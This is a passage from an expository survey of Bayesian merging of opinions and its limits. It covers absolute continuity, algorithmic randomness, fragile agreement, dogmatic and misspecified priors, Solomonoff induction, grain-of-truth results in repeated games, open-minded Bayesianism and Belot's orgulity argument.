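The bets help to explain why Miller and Sanchirico consider absolute continuity such a strong assumption. It rules out every lasting disagreement that two people could bet on, so without some separate reason to expect it, we are more or less assuming the agreement we wanted to explain. Kalai and Lehrer's converse supports this by showing that absolute continuity is equivalent to agreement about the whole future. An equivalent condition can still be useful if it is easier to check than the conclusion. We could check it for observers 1 and 2 by looking at their prior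 curves, but we may have no comparable check for two people with complicated opinions about each other's behaviour. Miller and Sanchirico suggest looking for assumptions about belief that come from an understanding of how people behave.

### Agreeing about what looks random

Zaffora Blando offers another way to understand what two observers need to have in common. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair expects the frequency of heads to tend to 1/2, along with many other long-run regularities. If we called an infinite sequence random for that person only when it had every property to which they give probability 1, no sequence would be random. For any sequence s, every other sequence has the property of differing from s, so the person gives that property probability 1, but s itself lacks it.

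The theory of algorithmic randomness avoids this problem by considering only properties that a computer program can test in a precise sense. There are only countably many programs, so the sequences that fail at least one test still have a total probability of 0. Under one standard definition, a sequence is computably random for an observer if, roughly, no computable betting strategy can win unlimited money on it at the observer's own odds. Two other standard definitions, Martin-Löf randomness and Schnorr randomness, use somewhat different tests.

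Zaffora Blando considers observers whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. If every sequence that is random according to $Q$ is also random according to $P$, then $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies. This holds for all three definitions of randomness. Zaffora Blando interprets the condition as agreement about the uniformity of nature, because the observers expect compatible long-run regularities in the data even though they disagree about particular events.

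These conditions are stricter than absolute continuity, so they won't satisfy anyone who already thinks absolute continuity is too strong an assumption. But they describe the shared assumption as a belief about patterns in the data, which is easier to discuss than a list of events with probability 0.

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem allows an exceptional set of sequences on which the observers never agree, but it does not identify them. Huttegger and colleagues use agreement to characterise randomness. Roughly, they show that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for an observer if and only if every suitable rival's next-toss forecasts approach the observer's along that sequence, fast enough for the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the forecasts to have a finite sum. A rival is suitable if computable and if the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the observer's favour stays below some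 fixed limit. A computable rival who gives the observer's distribution a positive prior probability $w$ meets this condition, since the limit is then $\ln(1/w)$.

### Same forecasts, different explanations

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem is about people who see the same data but can start with different priors. They come to agree only about the data they share, and may still disagree about what produced it. QuantEcon contrasts the theorem with a 1976 one by the game theorist Robert Aumann, about people who have the same prior but different private information. If these people know each other's posteriors for an event, know that they know them, and so on, those posteriors must be equal.

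Suppose Charlie tosses a coin out of sight and sends the results to Alice and Bob, who can't tell whether he has left any tosses out. They consider three hypotheses, and every result they receive is heads.

| Hypothesis | Alice at first | Alice eventually | Bob at first | Bob eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair and Charlie reports every toss | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The coin always lands heads | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
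| The coin is fair but Charlie reports only heads | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

Each report of heads halves the odds that the coin is fair and the reporter honest, relative to either of the other hypotheses. But every report is certain to be heads if the coin always lands heads, and also if the reporter mentions only heads. The reports therefore cannot change the odds between those two hypotheses, so Alice stays at 2 to 1 and Bob at 1 to 2.

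Alice and Bob both began by giving a probability of 0.4 to reports that behave like tosses of a fair coin and 0.6 to an endless run of heads, so the distance $d_n$ between their forecasts of the reports has always been 0. They agree only about this kind of evidence. If Charlie now let them watch a toss for themselves, Alice would give heads a probability of 5/6 and Bob would give it 2/3.

### A little doubt about what the evidence means

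Two explanations fit Charlie's reports equally well. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that disagreement can last even when each observer is almost certain that the data will reveal the answer. In its main example, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and observers see a long series of signals, each either $a$ or $b$. Observers in the usual model know how often each signal appears in each state, but in this example they are slightly unsure.

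Let $f_A(r)$ be an observer's prior density for a long-run frequency $r$ of signal $a$ if the state is A, and define $f_B(r)$ in the same way for B. After enough signals, everyone knows $r$. The observer's odds then approach

$$\frac{\text{prior credence in A}}{\text{prior credence in B}}\times\frac{f_A(r)}{f_B(r)}.$$

More signals cannot remove a disagreement about the densities, because those densities describe what the frequency means.

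An example shows why a small doubt can matter. Suppose Dana expects $a$ to make up about 80% of the signals in state A and 20% in state B, while Eli expects about 60% and 40%. Each has a prior credence of 1/2 in A and allows for being wrong about the frequencies. For each state, their densities over the frequency $r$ of $a$ are proportional to $1/(s^2+(r-c)^2)$, a Cauchy curve that peaks at the expected frequency $c$ and has a very small spread $s$.

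If the frequency turns out to be 80%, Dana becomes almost certain of A. Eli is surprised, because Eli expected a frequency 0.2 away from this in state A and 0.4 away in state B. With a very small $s$, the ratio of Eli's densities is close to $0.4^2/0.2^2=4$, so Eli's credence in A settles near 0.8. If the frequency turns out to be 60%, Eli becomes almost certain of A and Dana settles near 0.8. Each of them therefore expects to learn the state and expects the other to remain uncertain. Making $s$ smaller only makes each of them more confident in this prediction.

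Throughout, the observers increasingly agree about the next signal. Their densities are positive everywhere, so their predictive distributions are mutually absolutely continuous, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies. But an investor or a policymaker may care more about the state than the next signal. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of economists evaluating a policy. They want to know what the policy will do, and predicting other researchers' estimates correctly is not much use to them.

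If $s$ were exactly 0, Eli would be certain that the frequency was either 60% or 40%. Eli would attribute an observed frequency of 80% to chance, however many signals arrived, and would become certain of A. Dana and Eli would then agree about the state, but only because Eli refused to question the model. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this an unattractive feature of the usual assumption.

They defend their alternative with the example of a university president who is deciding on a promotion and has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with five papers in the journal looks better than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. Similarly, traces of nuclear material at three sites may suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country would suggest a faulty detector.

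Whether lasting disagreement survives as the doubt shrinks depends on how quickly the observers' densities fall off at surprising frequencies. If Dana and Eli had used bell curves with a standard deviation of $s$, the ratio of Eli's densities at 80% would have been $e^{0.06/s^2}$. This is about 400 when $s=0.1$ and grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, so both would have learned the state. Acemoglu and colleagues find more generally, under a technical condition on how the ratios behave, that agreement is fragile if the densities fall off like a power of the distance, but not if they fall off exponentially or faster. Their main result is that for any version of the usual model, some tiny doubt, but not necessarily every one, would produce lasting disagreement. Still, few people have firm opinions about which kind of doubt they have, just as few have firm opinions about the rare faces of Freedman's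 infinite die.

They also prove that observers can agree for a long time before their credences diverge. Suppose $s=0.001$ and 80% of the signals are $a$. After 30 signals, the disagreement seems to be over. Eli's credence in A is above 0.99, because the results still look like a lucky run from a 60% source. After 200 signals, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and Eli's credence is back down to about 0.81.

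### Uncertain evidence

Dana and Eli at least know which signals they have seen. People are sometimes unsure even of that, for example when they glimpse a coin in poor light. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires them to treat some piece of evidence as certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. If a glimpse leaves someone with a new credence in heads, their new credence in any other proposition $A$ is

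$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\text{heads})\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{heads})+P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\text{tails})\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{tails}).$$

Suppose observers 1 and 2 glimpse the first toss and both become 90% confident that it landed heads. Observer 1 would forecast heads on the second toss with probability 0.2 after a head and 0.1 after a tail, so the new forecast is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.1=0.19$. The same calculation gives 0.89 for observer 2.

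Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid", meaning that it fixes the new credences in the possible observations. As Stewart and Nielsen state the result, the observers must have the same new credences in these observations at every stage, and $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Observers must also expect their later credences to equal their earlier ones on average. Finally, events that were very improbable under the prior must remain improbable at every stage, by a standard that does not loosen as the evidence accumulates. Under these conditions, the observers' forecasts draw together almost surely under $Q$, because the observers apply the same weights to conditional forecasts that are themselves getting closer.

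Huttegger also considers "fluid" evidence, whose effect on a credence depends on what the credence was before. Suppose the glimpse multiplies each observer's odds on heads by nine. Observer 1's credence that the first toss landed heads goes from 1/9 to 9/17, or 0.53, while observer 2's goes from 8/9 to 72/73, or 0.99. The same experience leaves them with different credences about what they saw. Huttegger shows that with evidence of this kind their opinions need not merge, even if both update correctly forever.

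## Dogmatic priors and priors that leave out the truth

Two people who see the same clear evidence can disagree forever if their priors rule out different things. A credence of 0 stays at 0 after any evidence, as with the moon and the green cheese. A credence of 1 is just as fixed. If $P(H)=1$, the negation of $H$ has credence 0 and keeps it, so

$$P(H\mid E)=1-P(\text{not }H\mid E)=1$$

for any evidence $E$ with positive probability.

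Suppose Fay is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30, and Gus is certain that it is 0.75. They watch the simulated run of 600 tosses with 386 heads. That is 18 standard deviations above the 180 heads Fay expected and six below the 450 Gus expected. Both put the difference down to luck, because each of their priors gives zero probability to any other chance of heads. Fay still gives heads a probability of 0.30 on the next toss, and Gus still gives it 0.75. The total variation distance between their forecasts is therefore 0.45 for the next toss, 0.87 for the next ten, above 0.9999 for the next hundred, and exactly 1 for the infinite sequence of all future tosses. These distances were the same before the first toss, and no further tosses will change them.

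Fay's mistake can be expensive even though Fay's credences are coherent. If Gus pays Fay 52.5 cents before every toss for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, Gus is $71 ahead after the 600 tosses, and Fay still expects to win the money back.

Certainty about a single result causes a different problem. Someone who is sure that a coin has two heads gives tails a probability of 0. If the coin lands tails, updating would mean dividing by 0, so Bayes's theorem yields no new credence.

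### Merging or polarization

Most pairs of people are less extreme than Fay and Gus. Ann split her credence equally between a fair coin and a 0.65 coin, and Carol split hers between a fair coin and a 0.3 coin, so each took seriously one hypothesis that the other ruled out. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a theorem about such mixed cases. Relative to any distribution $Q$, we can split a distribution $P$ into two parts,

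$$P=\delta P_a+(1-\delta)P_s,$$

where $P_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, and $P_s$ and $Q$ are mutually singular. The number $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that $Q$ gives positive probability to every finite string of results that has positive probability under $P$. Then someone with distribution $P$ must give probability $\delta$ to the event that the distance between the two forecasts of the whole future tends to 0, and probability $1-\delta$ to the event that it tends to 1. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law.

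For Ann, $\delta$ is 1/2. She expects to merge with Carol if the coin is fair and to polarize if it is the 0.65 coin. She is certain that the distance will neither settle at 0.6 nor swing up and down forever.

The proof treats $P$ as if a coin toss selected $P_a$ with chance $\delta$ and $P_s$ with chance $1-\delta$. If the toss selects $P_a$, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies and the forecasts merge. If it selects $P_s$, some event has probability 1 under $P_s$ and probability 0 under $Q$. Updating cannot change either probability, so the distance stays at 1. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem is the special case $\delta=1$.

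"Polarization" may suggest more conflict than the law implies, because the distance covers the whole future. Someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.65 must expect to polarize with observer 1 in this sense, but also expects observer 1's next-toss forecasts to approach their own. By contrast, if Ann and Carol watch a 0.65 coin, Carol becomes nearly certain that it is fair, and their next-toss forecasts end up 0.15 apart.

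People can also move in opposite directions after a single piece of evidence, even if none of their credences are 0 or 1. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party. They then learn that candidate 1 has won the first party's primary and candidate 3 has won the second's.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins, before | First party wins, after |
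|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The first expert thought candidate 1 was the weakest of the four, and so takes the news as bad for the first party. The second expert thought candidate 1 was the strongest, and so takes it as good. Two people move apart in this way if and only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the less confident person and above 1 for the other. So the experts disagree partly about what the evidence means.

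A dogmatic disagreement can also make two people certain of opposite answers to a question on which both had open minds. Suppose one person is certain that there is life on Mars, another is certain that there isn't, and both consider a coin fair. Take the proposition that either there is life on Mars and the coin lands heads, or there is no life and it lands tails. Both people give it a credence of 1/2. When they see the coin land heads, the first person's credence goes to 1 and the second's goes to 0, and both stay there.

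Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. A rule requiring it would have to specify a distribution that everyone's prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to, but when there are uncountably many possibilities, no single distribution works for every prior. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that decisions about which hypotheses get zero priors help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make a community's agreement about zero priors true by definition, so we could no longer ask whether scientists really have such similar priors.

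### When every hypothesis is false

If Fay had given a chance of 0.75 a prior of one in a million, she would have reached even odds between 0.30 and 0.75 after about 59 tosses of a 0.65 coin. After more tosses, she would have become nearly certain of 0.75, which is also wrong.

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the true distribution of the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis are almost never satisfied in practice. More data usually reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not fix a misspecified model.

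In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where the posterior goes in this situation. Suppose the observations are independent and come from a data law $Q$, and compare two false hypotheses, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The average change in the log odds on $R_1$ against $R_2$ is

$$E_Q\!\left[\ln\frac{R_1(x)}{R_2(x)}\right]=D(Q\,\|\,R_2)-D(Q\,\|\,R_1)$$

per observation. The hypothesis with the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth therefore gains. Under Berk's conditions, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is.

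Suppose Hana gives a credence of 1/2 each to chances of 0.30 and 0.75, when the coin's real chance of heads is 0.65. The divergences are 0.260 and 0.025, so the log odds on 0.75 grow by an average of 0.235 per toss. After 20 tosses with 13 heads, the odds are about 110 to 1. After 100 tosses with 65 heads, they are about 16 billion to 1. Hana is now nearly certain of the false hypothesis that the chance is 0.75, and her forecasts will stay about 0.10 too high. If she had given 0.65 a prior of 1/1,000 and divided the rest equally between the other two, it would have become as probable as 0.75 after about 250 tosses.

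If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle. A coin with a chance of about 0.529 is equally far from 0.30 and 0.75. Hana's log odds then wander with no average trend, and after 10,000 tosses they are typically about 97 away from 0. She is almost always nearly certain of one of the two values, but she keeps switching between them.

*Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* notes that Berk's papers assume independent data and put strong conditions on the models. It also describes a later result for dependent data and compares Bayesian updating to natural selection. Updating multiplies a hypothesis's probability by its likelihood divided by the average likelihood, so hypotheses with above-average likelihood gain share, as organisms that reproduce faster than average do. To dominate the posterior, a hypothesis only has to do better than the others being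 considered.

### The wrong margin of error

A misspecified model can estimate the right quantity and still give a misleading margin of error. Suppose a machine repeats its previous result with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so that heads and tails come in long runs. An observer assumes independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads and puts a flat prior on that chance. The posterior settles around 0.5, the long-run frequency of heads. But the results carry much less information about that frequency than independent tosses would, and the observed frequency varies three times as much as the observer expects. The observer's 95% intervals therefore contain the true frequency only about half the time, even after a million tosses. The forecasts are also poor, because they stay near 0.5 although the next result matches the last one 90% of the time.

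The nearest hypothesis in Kullback-Leibler divergence may also be bad for the purpose at hand. Suppose a laboratory repeatedly weighs a 20-gram object, and in 1% of cases someone misplaces a decimal point and records 200. The laboratory's model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The nearest bell curve is centred on the average of all the readings, including the mistakes, which is 21.8 grams in the long run. After 10,000 readings the laboratory would report roughly 21.8 ± 0.01 grams. Jewson explains that a few strange readings have so much influence because the penalty for giving a reading the probability density $p$ is $-\ln p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A curve with heavier tails would give occasional large errors a higher density, so they would shift the estimate less.

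If we know that every hypothesis is false, we cannot read Hana's posterior as the probability that the coin's chance is 0.75. One alternative that Jewson describes comes from Bissiri and colleagues (2016). Of all distributions $q$ over the hypotheses, the posterior minimises

$$E_q[-\ln(\text{likelihood})]+D(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises departures from the prior. The posterior is a compromise between the two, whether or not any hypothesis is true. People who accept these penalties therefore have a reason to keep using Bayes's theorem, but it does not give them a probability that a hypothesis is true.

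### Data that make the curve worse

A misspecified posterior can fail to find even the best hypothesis available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a fairly simple problem where this happens. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from a number $X$. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they pick $X$ at random between −1 and 1, and $Y$ is random noise around 0. If it lands tails, both numbers are exactly 0. The best prediction of $Y$ is therefore always 0.

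The model contains polynomial curves of every degree up to 50, with a substantial prior probability on the simplest one, a flat line. It wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, when the points at (0, 0) have none. The flat line at 0 is still the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it makes the best predictions. Yet with 100 data points, the Bayesian curve wiggles noticeably and predicts badly. In versions of the experiment with many separate input variables, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models as data accumulated.

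The points at (0, 0) cause the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the right line. A mixture of wiggly curves can make precise predictions at $X=0$ and vague ones elsewhere, if the curves nearly agree at 0 and disagree everywhere else, but no single curve in the model can do this. The mixture may therefore give the data a higher probability than the best single curve does, so the wiggly curves keep their posterior weight even though their average predicts $Y$ poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen applied the same method only to the points where the model was correct, it worked well.

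Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ before multiplying it by the prior. With $\eta=1$ this is ordinary updating, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, computes $\eta$ from the data. In the polynomial example $\eta$ was about 0.4, so 100 points counted like 40, and the predictions became good again. For the machine that produces long runs, a power of 1/9 would correct the margin of error, but the forecasts would still be near 0.5.

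Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that more research is needed to tell whether such failures happen with real data. Standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had serious problems in their tests. Still, the example shows that a Bayesian with a false model doesn't always end up with the best hypothesis in it. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best hypothesis need considerably stronger conditions when the model is false than when it is correct.

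### One prior for every computable law

We could try to avoid misspecification by leaving nothing out. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in the 1960s that comes close. Call a data law computable if a computer program can calculate the probability of any finite string of results as accurately as we like. The laws of a fair coin and a 0.65 coin are computable, and so are the laws of the machines that alternate or produce long runs. There are only countably many programs, so we can give each computable law $Q_i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and use the mixture

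$$M(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n).$$

Solomonoff gave a program $k$ bits long a weight of about $2^{-k}$, so simpler laws get more weight.

$M$ has a grain of truth whichever computable law generates the data, so the $\ln(1/w)$ bound on total forecasting error applies. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69. Legg writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that one might consider the problem of sequence prediction solved if Solomonoff's model were computable. $M$ would have little trouble even with a coin whose chance of heads is not a computable number. A flat prior's forecasts follow a computable law, so $M$ would do almost as well as an observer with that prior.

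However, no program can calculate $M$, because some programs run forever without producing an answer and no general procedure can identify them all. We can approach the value of $M$ by running more programs for longer, but we never know how close we are.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If a law's program is 1,000 bits longer in one language than in another, the error bound for that law rises by about 693. The usual reply is that this difference is finite and its effect disappears in the long run. A common reply to the complaint that $M$ is not computable is that we can use computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as $M$. Someone who uses an approximation therefore can't rely on the language's influence disappearing in the long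 run. Anyone can design a language in which their favourite law has a very short program, so the prior again depends on personal opinion.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, had already found a more basic obstacle in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Take any computable method of forecasting coin tosses, and construct a sequence as follows:

1. Calculate the method's probability of heads on the next toss, given the results so far.
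2. If it is 1/2 or more, make the next result tails. Otherwise make it heads.
3. Repeat.

The method never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the result that comes up. But the sequence is computable, because the method is, so somebody who knew how we constructed it could predict every result with certainty. Observer 1's forecasts for heads start at 1/9, and the construction produces seven heads and then alternates forever, starting with tails. The pattern is simple, but observer 1 never notices it because they treat order as irrelevant.

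Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. $M$ avoids this result only because its forecasts are uncomputable, which makes the sequence that would defeat it uncomputable too. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses a generalization of Putnam's argument to show that Solomonoff's attempt at a universal method fails. If we allow forecasters to go beyond what a computer can calculate, we must allow data laws to do the same, and the construction works again. Sterkenburg concludes that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is universal, because each needs restrictive assumptions that help in some circumstances and lead to failure in others.

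### Players who predict each other

Putnam's sequence requires something to work against the forecaster, as an opponent in a game may do, so it is less contrived than it seems. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If each player also plays a best reply to their beliefs, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

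Priors that meet this condition are hard to find. Each player's strategy is the best reply to that player's beliefs about the other, so each prior must include a strategy that the other player chose using their own prior. In game theory, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about strategies in that class.

Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each gains by defecting. Consider the strategies "cooperate until round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", for every $t$, together with the strategy that never defects first. Someone who expects an opponent to use one of these should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and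 then defect first. That plan is also on the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Because tit-for-tat cooperates again once its opponent does, the best plan may now involve returning to cooperation after a defection, and no strategy on the list does that.

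In 1997 John Nachbar proved that for many games no class of strategies can have all of these properties: players can learn to predict every strategy in the class, it contains good replies to their beliefs, it is closed under simple changes such as swapping the names of two actions, and it contains suitable non-random versions of its random strategies. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, partly shows why. If the class contains my predictable strategy, it also contains strategies that do the opposite of what I expect.

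Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related problem in 2001. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, such ties almost surely disappear. The players then stop randomising, and a player who had learned to predict the other would exploit those predictions. So the players must either fail to learn or fail to act rationally on what they have learned.

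Leike and colleagues found a large class by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. Given a program and a number $p$, it reports whether the program will output heads with a probability above or below $p$, even if that program queries the oracle too. Putnam's trick would be to write a program that queries the oracle on whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputs the less likely one. The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, so both answers are acceptable. With this oracle, the class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class.

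Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give one. Bayesian players who know the game and share the oracle come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because some random strategies in the class have no suitable non-random version.

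When players do not know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough for good play. A Bayesian may avoid an action that might cause permanent harm, and so never find out that it is safe. To guarantee convergence in unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use players who explore more by occasionally picking a hypothesis at random according to their posterior and acting for a while as if it were true.

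The oracle is a demanding assumption. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles, but nobody can tell how good the approximation is at any given time. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the grain-of-truth condition to agents that are part of the world they predict. If the condition holds, these agents learn to predict themselves and one another consistently.

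### Adding hypotheses later

Scientists work with a few theories at a time and add more when somebody thinks of them. The philosopher Abner Shimony allowed for this in a version of Bayesianism by including a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the theories proposed so far is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

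*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines three versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but both are symbols without definite values. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate with the likelihood of theories nobody has thought of. In the "silent" version, people state only their credences given that one of the current theories is true, and they may give a new theory any posterior they like. The "hybrid" version also works with the current theories, but a new theory must take its prior from the catch-all's limited reserve.

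If people add only finitely many theories, there is no problem, because once the true theory is on the list and the additions stop, they are ordinary Bayesians with a grain of truth. But people who have found the truth don't usually know it, so they may go on adding theories forever.

The silent version then easily loses its guarantee of convergence. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and this hypothesis is already on the observer's list. Someone repeatedly proposes a new theory that the next toss is certain to land tails, and the observer gives each one a posterior of 0.2. Each time, the forecast probability of tails is at least 0.2, although the true probability is 0.1.

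The reserve in the hybrid version limits the total prior of all the new theories. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this isn't enough, because people can design new theories to fit old data. Suppose a fair coin has landed 20 times, and someone proposes a theory on which exactly those 20 results were certain. Its likelihood is about a million times that of the fair coin. Even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, it ends up about 1,000 times as probable as the fair coin, so the observer adopts its forecast of the next toss, which can be badly biased. After more tosses discredit the theory, someone proposes another that fits the longer record perfectly. The reserve need not run out, because each new theory can have half the prior of the last. Fitting one extra toss doubles the theory's advantage in likelihood, which makes up for the smaller prior.

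This failure is surprising because the true hypothesis has a positive prior throughout. The usual argument fails because the theories come after the data they fit. An ordinary Bayesian who had included them from the start would have given a little probability in advance to those 20 results and to every other theory on the list. The open-minded observer credits the new theory with successful forecasts, even though nobody used it to make them.

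Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair removes that credit by setting a new theory's likelihood for the old data equal to the probability that the observer's own past forecasts gave those data. A theory that takes a 1/1,000 share of the prior therefore starts with a 1/1,000 share of the posterior, however well it fits the past. With this rule and a limited reserve, the observer's next-toss forecasts approach the true probabilities (weak merging) almost surely under the true data law, once somebody has proposed that law. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture, but have not proved, that forecasts of the whole future converge too.

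The repair has a drawback, because scientists often count old evidence in favour of new theories. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915. Under the new rule, the theory would have gained no support from explaining it. Sterkenburg and de Heide note the opposite worry, that we would count evidence twice if we let it support a theory it had suggested. The rule is safest when we cannot tell whether somebody tailored a theory to the data, but it seems too strict for a theory as constrained as Einstein's. It also does not determine when to look for new theories, and it gives no guarantee if nobody ever proposes the true one.

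Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) instead uses hypotheses that need not describe the data completely. An incomplete model might require every second toss to land heads and leave the other tosses unrestricted. Kosoy constructs a forecaster from a countable list of such models. If the true data law satisfies one of them, the forecasts come to satisfy it too, in a weaker sense than merging in total variation distance. The forecaster can therefore learn the pattern in every second toss even if no model on the list describes the law behind the rest.

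## Whether Bayesians must be too sure of reaching the truth

A person can take both answers to a question seriously, give positive probability to every finite string of data, and still swing between the two answers forever. Yet Lévy's theorem implies that anyone with coherent, countably additive credences must be certain that this won't happen to them. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, and that Bayesianism is therefore defective as an account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

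### Is the sequence eventually all zeros?

Belot imagines someone who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic. Zaffora Blando uses a simpler property, being eventually all zeros, as in 1011 followed by zeros forever. The observer can never settle whether a sequence has this property from the bits seen so far, because any finite string could be followed by only zeros or by infinitely many 1s.

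Suppose Iris has a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin generates the bits and 1/2 that the sequence is eventually all zeros. If it is, she gives probability $1/2^{k+1}$ to the last 1 being at position $k$, where $k=0$ means that there are no 1s at all, and she treats the bits before the last 1 as fair tosses. After $n$ bits with the most recent 1 at position $m$, her odds on the sequence being eventually all zeros are

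$$2^{\,n-2m}+2^{-(n+1)}.$$

Her credence is therefore at least 1/2 whenever the current run of zeros is at least as long as the sequence before it. Each new 1 brings her credence back below 1/2.

Now suppose the 1s are at positions 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, each position four times the last.

| Bits seen | Latest bit | Iris's credence in "eventually all zeros" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
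| 15 | 0 | 0.992 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 63 | 0 | above 0.999999999 |
| 64 | 1 | below $10^{-19}$ |

The 1s never stop, so the right answer is no. Iris becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer before each new 1, and the swings in her probability keep growing. Her posterior still concentrates around the true sequence, because every other sequence eventually conflicts with the bits. She fails only on the question of whether the sequence has the property.

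Before she sees any bits, Iris assigns probability 0 to this kind of failure. If the sequence is eventually all zeros, the final run of zeros outgrows everything before it and her credence tends to 1. If a fair coin generates the bits, the probability of a 1 at position $m$ followed by $m$ zeros is $1/2^{m+1}$. The expected number of such runs is the sum of these probabilities over all positions, which is 1/2. Because this is finite, the probability of infinitely many such runs is 0.

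### How common is failure?

Belot judges the size of the set of sequences on which Iris fails by topology instead of probability. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string has a finite continuation that rules out every sequence in the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. Any single sequence is nowhere dense, because a string can always continue with a bit that departs from it. Only countably many sequences are eventually all zeros, so they form a meagre set.

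Meagre sets are easier to understand through a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite strings of bits. The first player tries to make the sequence belong to a given set, and the second tries to keep it out. The second player can guarantee a win exactly when the set is meagre. Belot mentions that Stefan Banach proved a version of this result.

Suppose the opener tries to build a sequence on which Iris settles on the truth. After each of the opener's moves, the responder adds enough zeros to double the length of the string and then adds a 1. The zeros raise Iris's credence to at least 1/2 and the 1 lowers it back below 1/2, so she never settles. The set of sequences on which she succeeds is therefore meagre, which means that she fails on typical sequences.

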